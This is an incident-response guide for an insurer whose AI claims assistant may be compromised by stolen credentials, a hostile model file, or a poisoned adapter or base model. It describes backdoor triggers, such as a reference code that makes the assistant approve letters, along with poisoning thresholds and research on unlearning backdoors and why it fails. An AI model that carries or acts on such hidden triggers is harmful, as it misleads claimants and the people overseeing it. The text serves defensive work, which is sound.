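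"Every credential" includes those a program could fetch from a central password store, even if they were never on the machine. Datadog would start with credentials that can publish code, control builds, read shared secrets or create servers, because a thief can use them to reach other systems. Changing a password may not end open sessions, so the insurer has to cancel those too. HiddenLayer warns that a thief can use a stolen session cookie to bypass multi-factor login.

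The same steps apply to a hostile model file, but the insurer must also remove the file from its internal mirror and discard any converted copies. If an engineer opened the file only on an isolated machine that stored no passwords, the response may take less than an hour. The engineer deletes the machine, confirms that the network block held and checks whether anyone else downloaded the file.

Hugging Face responded to its July 2026 breach in much the same way. As a precaution, it also began replacing credentials not known to be affected. It used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days.

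Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. The insurer should have such a model ready, and it should be a different model from the one suspected of being compromised.

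### Responding to a poisoned model or dataset

Suppose a handler notices that the assistant approves every letter containing a certain reference code. The insurer has to stop using the affected version and restore a safe one, because replacing passwords would not help. It also has to remove the poisoned data and correct the decisions already made.

The insurer stops using the poisoned adapter and switches to an earlier one, or has handlers draft replies themselves until one is ready. The previous version may not be safe either. If a dishonest contractor's examples went into adapter builds 10, 11 and 12, the insurer has to return to build 9. If the poison is in the base model, going back to an earlier adapter is not enough. The insurer should restore the matching base revision, tokenizer and chat template along with the adapter, and keep the poisoned version in isolated storage for investigators.

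**To trace the source,** the insurer searches its saved datasets for the code and looks up who supplied the matching examples. If the trigger is unclear, it can try to work backwards from a wrong answer. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that uses as few as one affected test case to estimate which training examples caused a model's abnormal behaviour. In the paper's tests, removing those examples and retraining worked better than five other detection methods. The insurer could use these estimates to decide which of its 24,500 examples to read first, but the method may miss some of the poisoned ones.

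**Retraining without the source.** Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining on the remaining data fails if it still contains unidentified poison. If the insurer finds only 60 of 90 poisoned examples, the other 30 might still be enough to poison the new adapter, since 20 sufficed in one of Souly's fine-tuning experiments with a high learning rate. It is therefore safer to remove everything the contractor supplied, including examples that look harmless. The insurer then tests the new adapter with the known trigger and several variations of it.

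**Review past decisions.** If the affected version handled 1,000 letters a day for 30 days, the insurer has 30,000 decisions to check. It should begin with letters that contain the trigger, then run the rest through the clean version and compare the results. If the two versions disagree on 3%, handlers have 900 claims to review, or 150 hours of work at ten minutes each. The review should cover wrongly rejected claims as well as wrongly paid ones. The insurer also has to keep the affected answers out of future training data.

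The insurer can remove a poisoned retrieval document without retraining the model, but it still has to review the answers that used the document. The broker can only ask its supplier for an earlier version of the model or switch to another one, though it can still review its own decisions if it logged them.

### Removing a backdoor without full retraining

The insurer can train a new adapter cheaply, but it can't retrain a base model from scratch. If it can't replace the base model either, it can try unlearning, which means training the model to drop the unwanted behaviour. This is easier once the insurer knows the trigger.

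*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model had up to eight backdoors, such as switching to French or writing "MY NAME IS BOB" after three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary texts, 1% of which had the trigger inserted but kept their normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were enough. The same amount of training on text without the trigger left the backdoors working, so the insurer can't expect a little more ordinary fine-tuning to remove them.

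Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, training away the German trigger also disabled the French one. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, which is discouraging because the backdoor in Hu's experiment also produced fixed text, a download command. All the triggers Bouger and colleagues planted consisted of three rare words, so the models may have just learned to ignore that pattern. The method therefore looks promising for a trigger the insurer has found, but much less reliable against undiscovered ones.

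Another common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to give the attacker's answer less often. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can fail in models that sort text into categories. The training raises the model's error on poisoned examples, which is

error = −log(probability of the attacker's category).

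This lowers the probability of that category, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the other categories become more likely. The trigger may then lead to a different wrong answer. At the insurer, letters with the code might go from automatic approval to automatic rejection, and the model would pass a test that counted only wrongful approvals.

Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. Their method minimises

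task error + 1.0 × change in prediction + 0.1 × change in activations + 0.05 × distance from the old weights.

The two middle terms measure how much the trigger affects the model, and the last discourages unnecessary changes. The researchers judged each method by how close its accuracy on triggered text came to that of a model retrained on clean data. Their method came closer than the best alternative in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack.

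That count makes the method look more dependable than it is. In one of the 30 wins, a Mistral model classified news articles, and the trigger was a rare sentence structure. The repaired model classified 46.8% of triggered articles correctly, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model. This result counted as a win because the best alternative did slightly worse. The study also covered only classification, so it doesn't show that the method would work on an assistant that writes letters.

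Attackers can also target unlearning. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes how poisoning the examples a model is meant to forget can let a trigger bring the forgotten behaviour back. The insurer should therefore retrain a poisoned adapter and replace a poisoned base model. Unlearning is best used as a temporary measure, for work that somebody checks.

### Records the insurer needs beforehand

Both procedures depend on records that the insurer can't recreate after an attack:

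| Record | What the insurer uses it for |
|---|---|
| A bill of materials and lock file for every build, including old ones | Finding the images that contain a bad release |
| Build and installation logs, including those from laptops | Finding the machines that may have run it |
| A list of the credentials each service can reach | Deciding what to cancel and replace |
| Logs of outbound connections and of credential use | Checking whether data left and whether a thief used it |
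| Clean copies of images, libraries and models, with their hashes | Rebuilding or going back |
| Frozen datasets, with the source of each example and the adapters trained on it | Removing a source and finding every affected adapter |
| The model version, template, retrieved passages and final decision for each answer | Finding the decisions to review |

The insurer should store these records on a separate system so that the affected machines can't alter or delete them. It also has to decide how long to keep them. A backdoor may not be discovered until a year after training, but the logs contain customers' personal details, which the insurer can't keep indefinitely.

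### Who has to be told

Inside the insurer, the security team needs to reach the engineers who run the affected systems, the head of claims, the legal team and whoever can approve shutting the assistant down. The contact list should include deputies and be usable when the company's email is down.

Outside the insurer, suppliers need to know if their keys may have been stolen, and customers may need to know if their data leaked or the assistant mishandled their claims. The insurer should also warn the registry or hub that distributed the component. Thirteen user reports about the malicious LiteLLM releases sped up PyPI's review. After its breach, Hugging Face informed law enforcement, advised users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact any affected parties.

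Some sectors have their own reporting rules. NHS England (2026) told health organisations that found evidence of the LiteLLM compromise to report it immediately to its national cyber security centre. Before an incident, the insurer's legal team should list the regulators it must notify and their deadlines.

### Practising the response

The insurer can test its response by picking a harmless library release from last month's builds and telling the team to treat it as malicious. The team then has to list every affected machine, image and credential. Whoever runs the exercise should install the release on one laptop and in one old image beforehand, to see whether the team finds both.

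Past attacks suggest that the insurer could have about two hours to replace its most important credentials. This estimate assumes that the insurer learns of an attack only when PyPI quarantines the release, that the quarantine comes as late as it did in March, and that the thieves begin testing stolen credentials as quickly as they did in October.

LiteLLM published scripts, contributed by users, that search build logs for the two malicious versions. The insurer could adapt them for the exercise but should correct two flaws. By default, the scripts search only until 12:44 UTC, 27 minutes before PyPI's quarantine, so they could miss an infected build. They also skip any build whose log is missing or inaccessible, then report "No matches found" if no other log contains a match. The insurer should list those builds as unknown.

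A second exercise can start with a contractor's name. The team has to find every adapter trained on that person's examples, switch back to a version trained without them, and list the claims to review. The team should make the switch during the exercise, because an old adapter may no longer run on the current software.

At least one exercise should take place on a weekend, because that is when the intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. The team should also test its analysis tools on real attack commands, since SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming the tools will work.
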